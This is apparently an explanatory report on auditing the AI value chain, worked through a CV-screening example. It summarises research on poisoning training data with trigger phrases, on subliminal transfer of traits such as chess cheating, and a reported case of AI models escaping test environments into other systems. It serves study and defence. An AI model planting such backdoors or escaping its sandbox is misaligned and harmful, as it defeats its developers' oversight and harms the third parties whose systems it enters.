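# Auditing Each Stage of the AI Value Chain

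## The stages of the AI value chain and the parts of an audit

The AI value chain is the sequence of organisations and activities, from data and computing to use, that produce a working AI system. In an audit, someone other than the maker of a stated object checks it against a stated criterion and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Because many organisations use AI systems they did not build, an auditor has to decide which organisations in the chain to examine, and for what. For example, an employer or a hospital may buy a product from a software company that built it on a model another company trained.

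*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) focuses on hiring because hiring products combine parts from several vendors, researchers have documented bias in them, and several jurisdictions already regulate them.

### One CV and five parties

An employer that receives several thousand job applications a month might buy a product to screen the CVs. The software vendor pays for access to a general-purpose language model trained by another company, meaning a model that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their own products. The company that trained the model is the model provider, the vendor is the integrator, and the employer is the deployer. The data suppliers, whose text and labels went into the model, are upstream (closer to the raw inputs), and the applicant is downstream.

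The data supplier decides which texts to collect, whom to hire for labelling and what instructions to give the labellers, but it usually knows little about the products that will depend on its data. The model provider controls training and decides when to replace the model with a new version. It can test the model as much as it likes, but it does not see the employer's applicants.

The integrator turns the model into a screening tool by adding a parser that sorts each CV into fields, writing instructions for the model, and designing the ranking. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, vendors can see little of how their tools perform for different customers, and may lack reliable demographic data on applicants or the legal right to use it. The employer chooses the vendor, sets the cut-off score and knows who got an interview. The law holds it responsible for discriminatory results, but it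 cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms and often receives only a high-level summary of them. The applicant can complain, contest a decision or sometimes opt out (with unknown consequences), but may not know that software read the CV.

Each company in the chain can give a language model standing instructions, known as system prompts, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company sees only its own. If the CV product starts to rank women lower, the integrator cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, the model provider's, or a combination of the two. Researchers call this limited visibility the "accountability horizon".

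*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses a system may not know its risks: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; suppliers may not realise that they have created a risk; or the risk arises only when their technologies interact, and so shows up only in use. A duty to share documents would help with the secrecy, but someone would still have to look for the risks that no supplier has noticed.

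### Stages and life cycles

The work behind the CV product falls into five stages:

- Data and labelling: collecting text, images or records, cleaning them, and paying people to annotate them.
- Computing: supplying the chips, data centres and cloud services on which models train and run.
- Model training: producing a general-purpose model from data and computing, and testing it before release.
- Adaptation and integration: fitting the model to a task, by further training on narrower data (fine-tuning), by instructions, or by connecting it to other software.
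- Deployment and monitoring: setting the product up for a particular use, applying it to people and watching the results.

Other papers divide the chain differently. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists four components (data, models, programs and infrastructure), while Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, name six roles, including intermediaries and consumers. The number of parts matters little, but for an auditor it is useful to divide the chain where evidence passes from one party to another.

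A life cycle divides the work by time, whereas a value chain divides it by organisation, so an auditor can use the first to decide when to test and the second to decide whom to ask. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a seven-stage life cycle by the standards institute NIST: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building and training the model, verifying and validating it, deployment, operation and monitoring, and use. In the CV example, data collection happens at least three times, at the data supplier, at the integrator (which may fine-tune on old CVs) and at the employer, which accumulates records of its own applicants. The integrator also goes through a whole life cycle every time it rebuilds the product.

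The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) is meant for companies across the value chain. The law firm Freshfields describes its audience as three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, hardware and investment; companies active in the AI system's life cycle, from planning to monitoring; and companies that use AI in their operations or products. On this reading, the life cycle is the middle part of the value chain.

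Attard-Frost and Widder (2023), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, trace the term "value chain" to Michael Porter's 1985 model of how a firm's activities turn inputs into valuable outputs. They argue that a supply chain follows goods one way and stops at the consumer, while a value chain also includes the money, information and know-how that flow back up, and the energy, water and minerals that the hardware consumes. Most writers on AI use "value chain" and "supply chain" interchangeably.

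### What a map of real companies shows

Actual companies do not divide as neatly as the five parties above. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps the ties between them. The researchers began with 36 providers of large models, ran web searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract from over 13,000 public documents who supplies, funds or works with whom. After filtering, the map held 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. Of 50 extracted relationships that the researchers checked by hand, 45 were fully correct, four had sources that they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

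The result is a network with loops in it. ByteDance, for instance, used OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Salesforce's venture arm invested in Anthropic, and Salesforce also has a partnership that lets its customers use Anthropic's model on data that Salesforce holds. Similarly, the vendor of a CV screener might rent its model through a cloud company, which puts one more organisation between the auditor and the evidence, or it might own part of the model provider whose work it is supposed to question.

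A few companies also account for much of the reported ties on the map. Cen and colleagues measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, HHI = Σs², where s is each company's share of the ties. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equally connected companies that would give the same HHI.

| Part of the network | Companies | Equivalent number of equals (1/HHI) | Share of ties held by the top 10% |
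|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 18.4 | 85.5% |
| Models | 1,204 | 27.6 | 84.6% |
| Data | 559 | 38.2 | 71.1% |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 51.0 | 80.0% |

The 740 companies in computing are thus about as concentrated as 18 companies with equal shares would be. These figures count publicly reported ties, which range from press releases to contracts worth billions, and the researchers expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Coverage is densest around the large model providers where the search began, so labelling subcontractors and makers of small components, such as CV parsers, are most likely to be missing. The figure for data is therefore the least reliable. The trend in concentration is less clear than its level, because the top tenth's share has drifted upward since the end of 2023 but 1/HHI has also risen, which alone would indicate a more even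 spread.

Because of this concentration, a sound audit finding about one widely used model is relevant to many products, and an error in the finding or a fault the auditor missed affects just as many.

### Taking an audit apart

An audit has five parts: an object, a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and an addressee. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a closely related scheme, developed at BABL AI, an auditing firm that has carried out bias audits of automated hiring tools required by New York City's Local Law 144. The deployment stage of the CV example shows what each part must contain.

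The **object** of an audit is what the auditor examines, and it must be more specific than "the AI". It would be, for example, a particular version of the product, with the employer's settings and cut-off score, as it screened applications for warehouse jobs between January and June. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that New York's law leaves it unclear what "the automated tool" is when a product combines a parser, a matching algorithm, a ranking and a threshold, and an employer can exploit that by defining the object narrowly. The object can also be much larger than a product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the leading AI companies should examine the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because checking one component can give a misleading picture of the overall risk.

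**Criterion.** Lam and colleagues ask for conditions that an auditor can verify or observe and that are precise enough to permit an unambiguous opinion. For the CV product, a common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. An auditor needs a limit on this ratio to decide whether the product passes. New York's law requires auditors to calculate selection rates but does not set a limit. The usual limit comes from older US guidelines on employee selection, which treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact.

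**Evidence.** Suppose 400 men and 300 women applied, and the product shortlisted 120 of the men and 66 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73. To rely on that ratio, the auditor needs the application records, the applicants' sex, and proof that the product's settings stayed the same throughout. Lam and colleagues say either the auditor can run the tests, or the audited company can run them and submit the results for the auditor to check. They favour the second option because it is more efficient and because an auditor who runs the tests is poorly placed to judge their quality. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. The choice matters more than usual in a value chain, because a company can submit evidence only about the part it can see.

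The **conclusion** here is that the product, as configured, did not meet the criterion. The auditor must also convey how much confidence the conclusion deserves, which is called assurance. If a third of applicants had not stated their sex, the ratio might still have been 0.73, but the assurance would have been lower. The conclusion also does not establish the cause of the ratio, which could be the training data, the parser, the ranking or the employer's cut-off.

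An audit needs an **addressee**, someone who can act on the finding. The employer wants to know whether to keep using the product, and the integrator wants to know what to repair. A rejected applicant wants to know whether she should have had an interview, which she cannot learn from a group average. Lam and colleagues want at least a restricted version of every result made public, so that people outside the contract can respond to it.

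### Audit, evaluation, impact assessment and supervision

People often use these words interchangeably, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, attributes mismatched expectations to this habit. An evaluation measures what a model or system does. The figure of 0.73 is an evaluation; it becomes part of an audit when an auditor compares it with the limit of 0.8 and vouches for the result. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models in partnership with the companies that build them, has said that nobody should treat its tests as meaningful oversight.

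An impact assessment is a study, usually done before a system is used, of how the system could affect people and what its makers or users will do about those effects. It is typically internal, and its output is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. Before buying the CV product, the employer might ask whether it would penalise career breaks or formatting that a screen reader produces. A bias audit confined to sex and ethnicity would not cover the formatting problem. Supervision is oversight by a public authority that can demand information, order corrections or impose penalties. An auditor has such powers only where a contract or law grants them.

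In practice, each activity informs the others. Auditors use impact assessments to decide which harms need a criterion, and evaluations to measure the system against those criteria. Their findings then show whether the predictions in the impact assessment held. Supervisors can compel access that an auditor would otherwise have to negotiate, but they also depend on audits. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that regulators mostly check compliance through documents and audit reports, without examining the system. Supervisors may therefore rely on a careless audit without anyone in a position to notice its flaws.

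### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

A company's own staff carry out an internal audit, ideally in a team separate from the people who built the system. It fits the definition of an audit only loosely, and Lam and colleagues class it as self-assessment. Its advantage is that internal auditors can read the code, question colleagues and test a product before anyone outside has seen it. But they need their employer's permission to pursue a line of inquiry, and Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests.

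A commissioned audit is done by an outsider under contract, and the terms vary widely. Bogen compares two companies that sell hiring technology. HireVue hired the firm ORCAA, required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, and did not state how much it had influenced the wording. Pymetrics hired university researchers, who published the contract and budget. The company could edit their findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars criticised even that arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

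Journalists, academics and campaigners carry out uninvited audits, with no contract or privileged access. The *Gender Shades* study compared the error rates of face-analysis products across combinations of gender and skin tone, and three major providers then substantially reduced the disparities. An outsider could similarly test the CV product by sending the employer applications that differ only in the name. She might well prove unequal treatment, but she would not learn whether the model or the cut-off caused it, and she might not notice if the vendor changed the product during the test. Lam and colleagues do not call such work an "audit" because the investigator lacks formal access. That seems too strict, since *Gender Shades* had an object, a measure and a public result, and led providers to change their products.

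### Four views on where audits should bear

Some would start with data, labour and computing, arguing that what happens at these stages affects every later product. Attard-Frost and Widder complain that the EU and Canadian proposals of 2023 set no requirements for hardware. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, focus on the companies that develop the most capable models, because outsiders cannot verify these companies' safety claims without access to confidential information. A third group focuses on deployment because, according to several submissions to NTIA, a system's actual effects depend on the context and on how the deployer runs it. A fourth group argues that auditors must cover every stage and the connections between them, since a parser, a ranking and a cut-off can discriminate in combination even when each looks fair alone.

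## The case for auditing data, labour and computing first

Those who would start upstream argue that one audit of a widely used dataset might replace many product audits, because a fault in the data can pass into every product built on it. They also point out that some harms happen before there is a product, such as the use of a writer's books without permission or very low pay for labelling. Testing a finished product, such as the CV screener, may not reveal these harms.

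*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument about reach to DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Users have downloaded it and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. Its predecessor, LAION-5B, was used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. The paper argues that fixing problems in such a dataset may work better than fixing them one by one in the models trained on it.

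*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that existing checks on AI mostly concern harm to individuals at or after the point of use. The paper's own map of harms starts with mining. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces over 70% of the world's cobalt, a metal used in electronics, and an estimated 40,000 of its miners are children. The map also includes harms that no single person can easily claim to have suffered, such as the climate impact of training thousands of models, each of which adds little. User complaints are unlikely to bring such harms to an auditor's attention.

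Marsh's essay for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, describes a case in which a product test would mislead. Companies including OpenAI and Meta outsourced the labelling of violent and abusive content to a firm called Sama, whose workers in Kenya earned $1.30 to $2 an hour. Some had answered adverts for call-centre jobs and moved to Kenya for the work. Their labels helped to make chatbots less likely to produce such content, so the finished product would score well on safety partly because of what these people had to read. Marsh accepts that the labelling protects others, including women targeted with degrading fake images, but denies that this can justify exploiting the labellers.

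Thomas and colleagues argue that AI auditors should build on existing supply-chain checks and add checks for what AI has made worse, such as the scale of data scraping and the energy used in training. They agree that laptops and search engines also depend on mines and cheap labour, but reject the objection that these harms therefore belong to supply-chain audits in general.

### A data audit, step by step

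Suppose the integrator fine-tuned its CV screener on several public text datasets and 200,000 old CVs from a recruitment agency, each labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable" by a recruiter. An auditor would start by listing these sources and noting who collected each one, when, and what others did to it afterwards. The usual record is a datasheet, which describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

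Datasheets become hard to manage when a developer combines hundreds of datasets, many of them already repackaged by someone else. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, and volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to find where the text originally came from. The team proposes "data provenance cards", which software generates in a standard format. A developer who merges two datasets can then join their cards.

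The next step is to check licences and consent. Mahari and colleagues gathered every licence that websites listed for a dataset, then looked for one that its creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required derived datasets to carry the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

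| Website | Datasets listed without a licence | Datasets listed with too permissive a licence |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

After the manual search, only about 30% of the datasets still had no licence. Most of the errors seem to come from people who mistook the code's licence for the data's. An integrator that relied on these websites could therefore have sold a product trained on data reserved for research. However, Mahari and colleagues recorded only the terms that creators had stated, and a creator who compiled other people's writing may have had no right to license it. They also found that the share of new datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use rose from an average of 20% in earlier years to 61% in 2023, so old licence records are a poor guide to newer data.

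An auditor needs separate evidence of consent, such as the notice that applicants saw when they sent the agency their CVs. The applicants sent them to find a job, and EU data protection law generally forbids reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose, even if the data are public, but California's law exempts much publicly available information. For scraped data, an auditor can also check whether the collector obeyed each website's instructions to crawlers. CommonPool draws on copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to refuse AI crawlers.

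The auditor then samples the content. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million entries, and used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and text within the images. The software made many mistakes, so people checked what it flagged. A keyword search for résumés returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working image. The researchers judged 805 of these to be legible and apparently real, and matched 168 to a person with an online profile, requiring at least three shared details such as an employer or a graduation year. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that is between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Some disclosed the applicant's disabilities, race, or children's birth dates.

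The auditor needs to keep the random seed, the search terms and the reviewers' decisions so that someone else can repeat the sample. Keeping a copy of the data is just as important. CommonPool is a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the images, and by April 2025, 21.4% of the addresses no longer worked. An auditor using the list then could not download some of the images used to train a model in 2023.

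A sample can also show whether a safeguard works. CommonPool's creators had used software to find faces so that the download program could blur them. The software had marked the face in only 119 of 139 sampled images that showed a face and came with a full name and a mention of religion, race or sexual orientation. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million images of real faces across the dataset. The datasheet had warned that sensitive data were very likely present and that the dataset was meant for research, but the licence allowed commercial use.

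To check how well a dataset represents different groups, the auditor needs counts by group and a population to compare them with. Mahari and colleagues scored how well a collection of datasets represents each country's languages. For each language, they multiplied the share of the country's people who speak it by the number of datasets containing it, then added up the results. If 60% of a country's people speak a language found in 10 datasets and 50% speak one found in 200, the score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 200 = 106. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest. The score can overstate representation because a dataset with one page of Swahili counts as much as one written entirely in Swahili. For the old CVs, the auditor would want counts by sex, age, occupation and career breaks, separately for those labelled suitable and unsuitable. The agency may not have recorded all of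 these.

The auditor checks the labels separately, using the instructions given to labellers and each labeller's answers before they were merged. Suppose two recruiters labelled the same 1,000 CVs and agreed on 800. If each marked 30% as suitable, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this and gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which is only moderate. A high kappa would not prove the labels fair, because two recruiters who both followed an instruction to reject applicants with career breaks would agree closely.

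Finally, the auditor checks removal requests, using a log of who asked for what, when, and what the supplier did about it. She can sample requests and search for the items in every version of the dataset still on offer. Hong and colleagues regard opt-out systems as weak protection, because people must first discover that they are in the dataset. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

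LAION-5B also shows that removing data may achieve little. In December 2023 its developers withdrew the dataset after the researcher David Thiel found images of child sexual abuse in it, and in August 2024 they released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links he had identified. The audit changed what new users could download, but it did not affect models already trained on the old version. A removal log should therefore also list the models trained on the dataset before each deletion.

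### The EU's public summary of training content

The integrator's auditor can ask for the records of the old CVs, but she may know almost nothing about the data used to train the general-purpose model that the system is built on. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of such models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models released earlier, and enforcement was due to start in August 2026. The official template has three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the kinds of data. The second lists data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by a model). The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

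Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and graded all five against 242 criteria. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Where the template has a question about whether the training data included scraped public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

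These grades rate the documents, so a provider could probably earn a good grade with a clear list that left out a source. The summary is also meant to be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, so the auditor can use it to decide which kinds of data to ask about, but not to draw a sample or check individual licences.

### Labour, energy and water

A labour audit starts with the chain of contracts, because a data supplier may use a contractor that uses a staffing agency. The auditor needs contracts, payslips and task logs to compare job adverts with the tasks people actually did, and to calculate their pay per hour, counting unpaid training and waiting time. She should also interview workers away from their managers, because a payslip does not show whether someone could refuse to look at violent material. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 have jointly recommended giving labellers that right.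 Thomas and colleagues welcome the recommendation but note that it does not cover workers earlier in the AI value chain, such as miners.

For energy and water, the auditor first decides whether to count only the final training run, for example, or also failed runs, everyday use and the making of the chips. She then needs the data centre's electricity and water readings, a log of which jobs ran on which machines, and the sources of the electricity. Dividing the total among products is harder. If training took 10 gigawatt-hours and the model answers 10 billion requests before the provider replaces it, each request accounts for 1 watt-hour of training. If the provider replaces the model after 5 billion requests, the figure doubles, although the CV screener has not changed. Auditing the training run once avoids having to divide its total among products.

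Thomas and colleagues found that there is no agreed way to measure AI's carbon footprint, and that its effects on water, mining and wildlife have been studied even less. They also warn against checking one harm in isolation. For example, a company that trains its models on cleaner electricity might increase demand for cobalt if that electricity relies on batteries.

Complexity is perhaps the biggest practical obstacle to auditing this far upstream. Intel took more than four years to understand its own supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers, and the integrator in the CV example has far less power to demand answers. Most existing schemes are also voluntary, which suits companies that benefit from poor conditions. Thomas and colleagues therefore want governments to create incentives for independent audits and certification, and to set up public monitoring where the market falls short. For labour,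 Marsh suggests that the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive may be a better tool than the AI Act.

### How many documents an auditor must read

Sampling works well for common faults, such as the résumés in CommonPool, but much less well for rare ones. If a share *f* of the documents is harmful and an auditor draws *n* at random, the probability that none of them is harmful is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful document, she must draw about 3/*f* documents.

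| Harmful documents in a billion | Chance that a sample of one million misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78% | 12 million |
| 2,500 | 8% | 1.2 million |
| 25,000 | practically zero | 120,000 |

At a minute per document, reading 12 million would take one person about 100 working years.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that as few as 250 documents in the training data can change how a language model behaves. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 "poisoned" documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every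 size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

The 250 documents were enough to poison even the largest models, which had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up only 0.00016% of those models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number needed stays the same as datasets grow, *f* shrinks and the auditor's sample has to grow with the dataset. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of 250 documents, she must read about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size, which would be over 150 million entries for one as large as CommonPool.

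Even so, 250 bad documents might not ruin the CV screener. Gibberish is an easy fault to learn and to notice, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a subtler attack, in which posts planted in public discussions favoured one of two rival answers. Models of different sizes absorbed the bias to a similar degree. But after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. This weakens the argument about reach, because a fault in the data can fade before it gets to a product, and only testing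 the trained model can show whether it has.

Auditors also have better methods than reading at random. For example, a program could scan all one billion documents for gibberish, though it would be less useful against fluent text written to look normal. The table assumes that a reviewer always recognises a harmful document. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs to read twice as many, and no sample is large enough for one who recognises none.

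### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

That last case may be real. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student can pick up a trait of the teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

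Dubiński and colleagues then tested more worrying traits. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and had it generate number sequences. A student trained on those sequences saw neither names nor French, yet it answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French and none of those with male names. In another test, the teacher was a model that cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The experiment with names is uncomfortably close to the CV example, since a screener trained on data that do not mention women might still learn to treat them differently.

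It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In the experiments with French and chess, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word or part of a word, which carry more information than the finished text. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* that a few hundred examples were enough with full probabilities, while tens of thousands of plain-text examples worked less well. A company that buys a file of synthetic CVs normally gets only the text. Still, Dubiński and colleagues raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% using only a teacher's written answers to unrelated questions.

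Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the original prompt, but in 12.9% with no prompt, close to its starting rate of 8.9%.

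Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect without LoRA, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. They also found it, though usually much weaker, between models that had started from different random values. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that this was impossible. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control model, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting values and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The risk is therefore probably greatest when a company fine-tunes a model on data generated by a version of the same model, as an integrator might well do.

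Cleaning the data may not remove the trait. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred just as often, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect.

### What provenance records add

If reading the data cannot reveal such a trait, an auditor can still ask where the data came from. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, argues that nobody can properly study how a synthetic item affected a model without a record of how the item was made. For a synthetic CV, that record would include the model that wrote it, the model's version and instructions, any fine-tuning, and the filters applied afterwards. The auditor could then test the teacher itself with male and female names.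 If someone discovers a fault in the teacher years later, the integrator can look up which of its products learned from that teacher.

The EU's template already has two fields for the models that generated synthetic data, one for models on the market and one for all others. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Hugging Face's otherwise good summary for SmolLM3 left out the first field and put its contents in the second.

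A small test with chest X-rays in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) supports the use of such records. The aim was to keep generated images from passing as real scans. Software that examined the pixels could not certify where an image came from, and adding it to a check of the records caused two of four genuine examinations to be rejected. A registry that required outside evidence for each claim rejected every unsupported one. When verification details were lost in transfer between organisations, one import program still treated the images as trusted, while another compared digital fingerprints of the files and marked their origin as unknown. Four examinations are very few, but the transfer problem applies to any dataset that passes from one organisation to another.

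The supplier usually writes the provenance record, and may be careless or dishonest. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a training run used the declared data, but acknowledges that these mean little unless the claims about the data are credible. For example, a proof could show that the integrator trained on a particular file of CVs without showing that the agency had the applicants' consent. Even an accurate record does not show whether the data did any harm. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) argues that a developer cannot tell from a synthetic example's source whether removing it would improve the model.

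## The case for auditing the companies that develop the models

A fault in training data may weaken before it reaches a product, and an auditor who samples the data may never find it. Some people would therefore start auditing one stage later, with the model provider. Judging by the map of AI companies, a few companies supply the models used in many products. The vendor of the CV screener and several of its competitors may well rent the same model.

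A shared model can have faults that are too small for any one customer to notice. Suppose a model leads its users to shortlist 30% of men and 29% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 33,000 CVs from each group. An employer with a few hundred applicants will not see it. The integrator could generate enough artificial CVs, but every other integrator would have to do the same, and repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

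Only the provider can redo the model's original training. The integrator can rewrite the model's instructions, filter its answers or fine-tune it, but usually has to accept a new version when the provider retires the old one.

Some risks also arise before there is a product to audit, because developers test unreleased models and use them for their own work, so an audit of the CV screener would miss these risks. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) used inside Anthropic, Google,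 Meta and OpenAI for risks from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The companies check their own models, but they also want to release them quickly. Brundage and colleagues compare this with aviation, where regulators let Boeing certify much of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes. Self-checks can also miss problems. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic overlooked for eleven months a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, and later had to revise a rating of chemical and biological risk. Outside testers at government institutes in the UK and US have found safety issues in unreleased models, and the developers fixed the issues before release.

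### What a frontier AI audit covers

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. The scheme only partly suits models whose weights (the parameters that training produces) anyone can download. It covers companies that greatly extend someone else's model, but not an ordinary integrator such as the CV vendor.

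The audit deals with four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons.
- Unintended behaviour that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, such as a system that permanently deletes critical files.
- Failures of information security, including theft of the weights or of customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or conversations that encourage self-harm.

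Brundage and colleagues tested this list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The four categories covered every incident except those that involved no frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, or did not cause very serious harm. The researchers deliberately left out slower effects on society, such as the loss of skills that people no longer practise. The list is still broader than current law, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act includes emergent social phenomena.

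### Why the auditor looks at the whole company

An auditor can assess a system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

She may have audited the best-behaved system. A provider runs many models at once, including research versions and versions for single customers, so an excellent result for its public chatbot may not apply to the model behind the CV screener. The company may also change the settings around a model, for example by loosening a filter or connecting a search engine, so that customers no longer use the system she tested.

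Safe components can also make an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work through a long task. Finally, a company that protects its public service well may still protect its stored models badly. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters, and thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies.

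To avoid these errors, an auditor has to study the models and their surrounding software together with the computing hardware and the company's governance, meaning who decides what and how. Records of hardware use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Studying governance helps her judge how far to trust the company's documents, because she learns who wrote them and whether that person's bonus depended on a launch date.

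### Four levels of assurance

An audit can establish more when the auditor has more time, can see more and has to rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very rough, and they made their feasibility forecasts in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost and feasibility |
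|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of one system and read selected internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; feasible by about mid-2026 |
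| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
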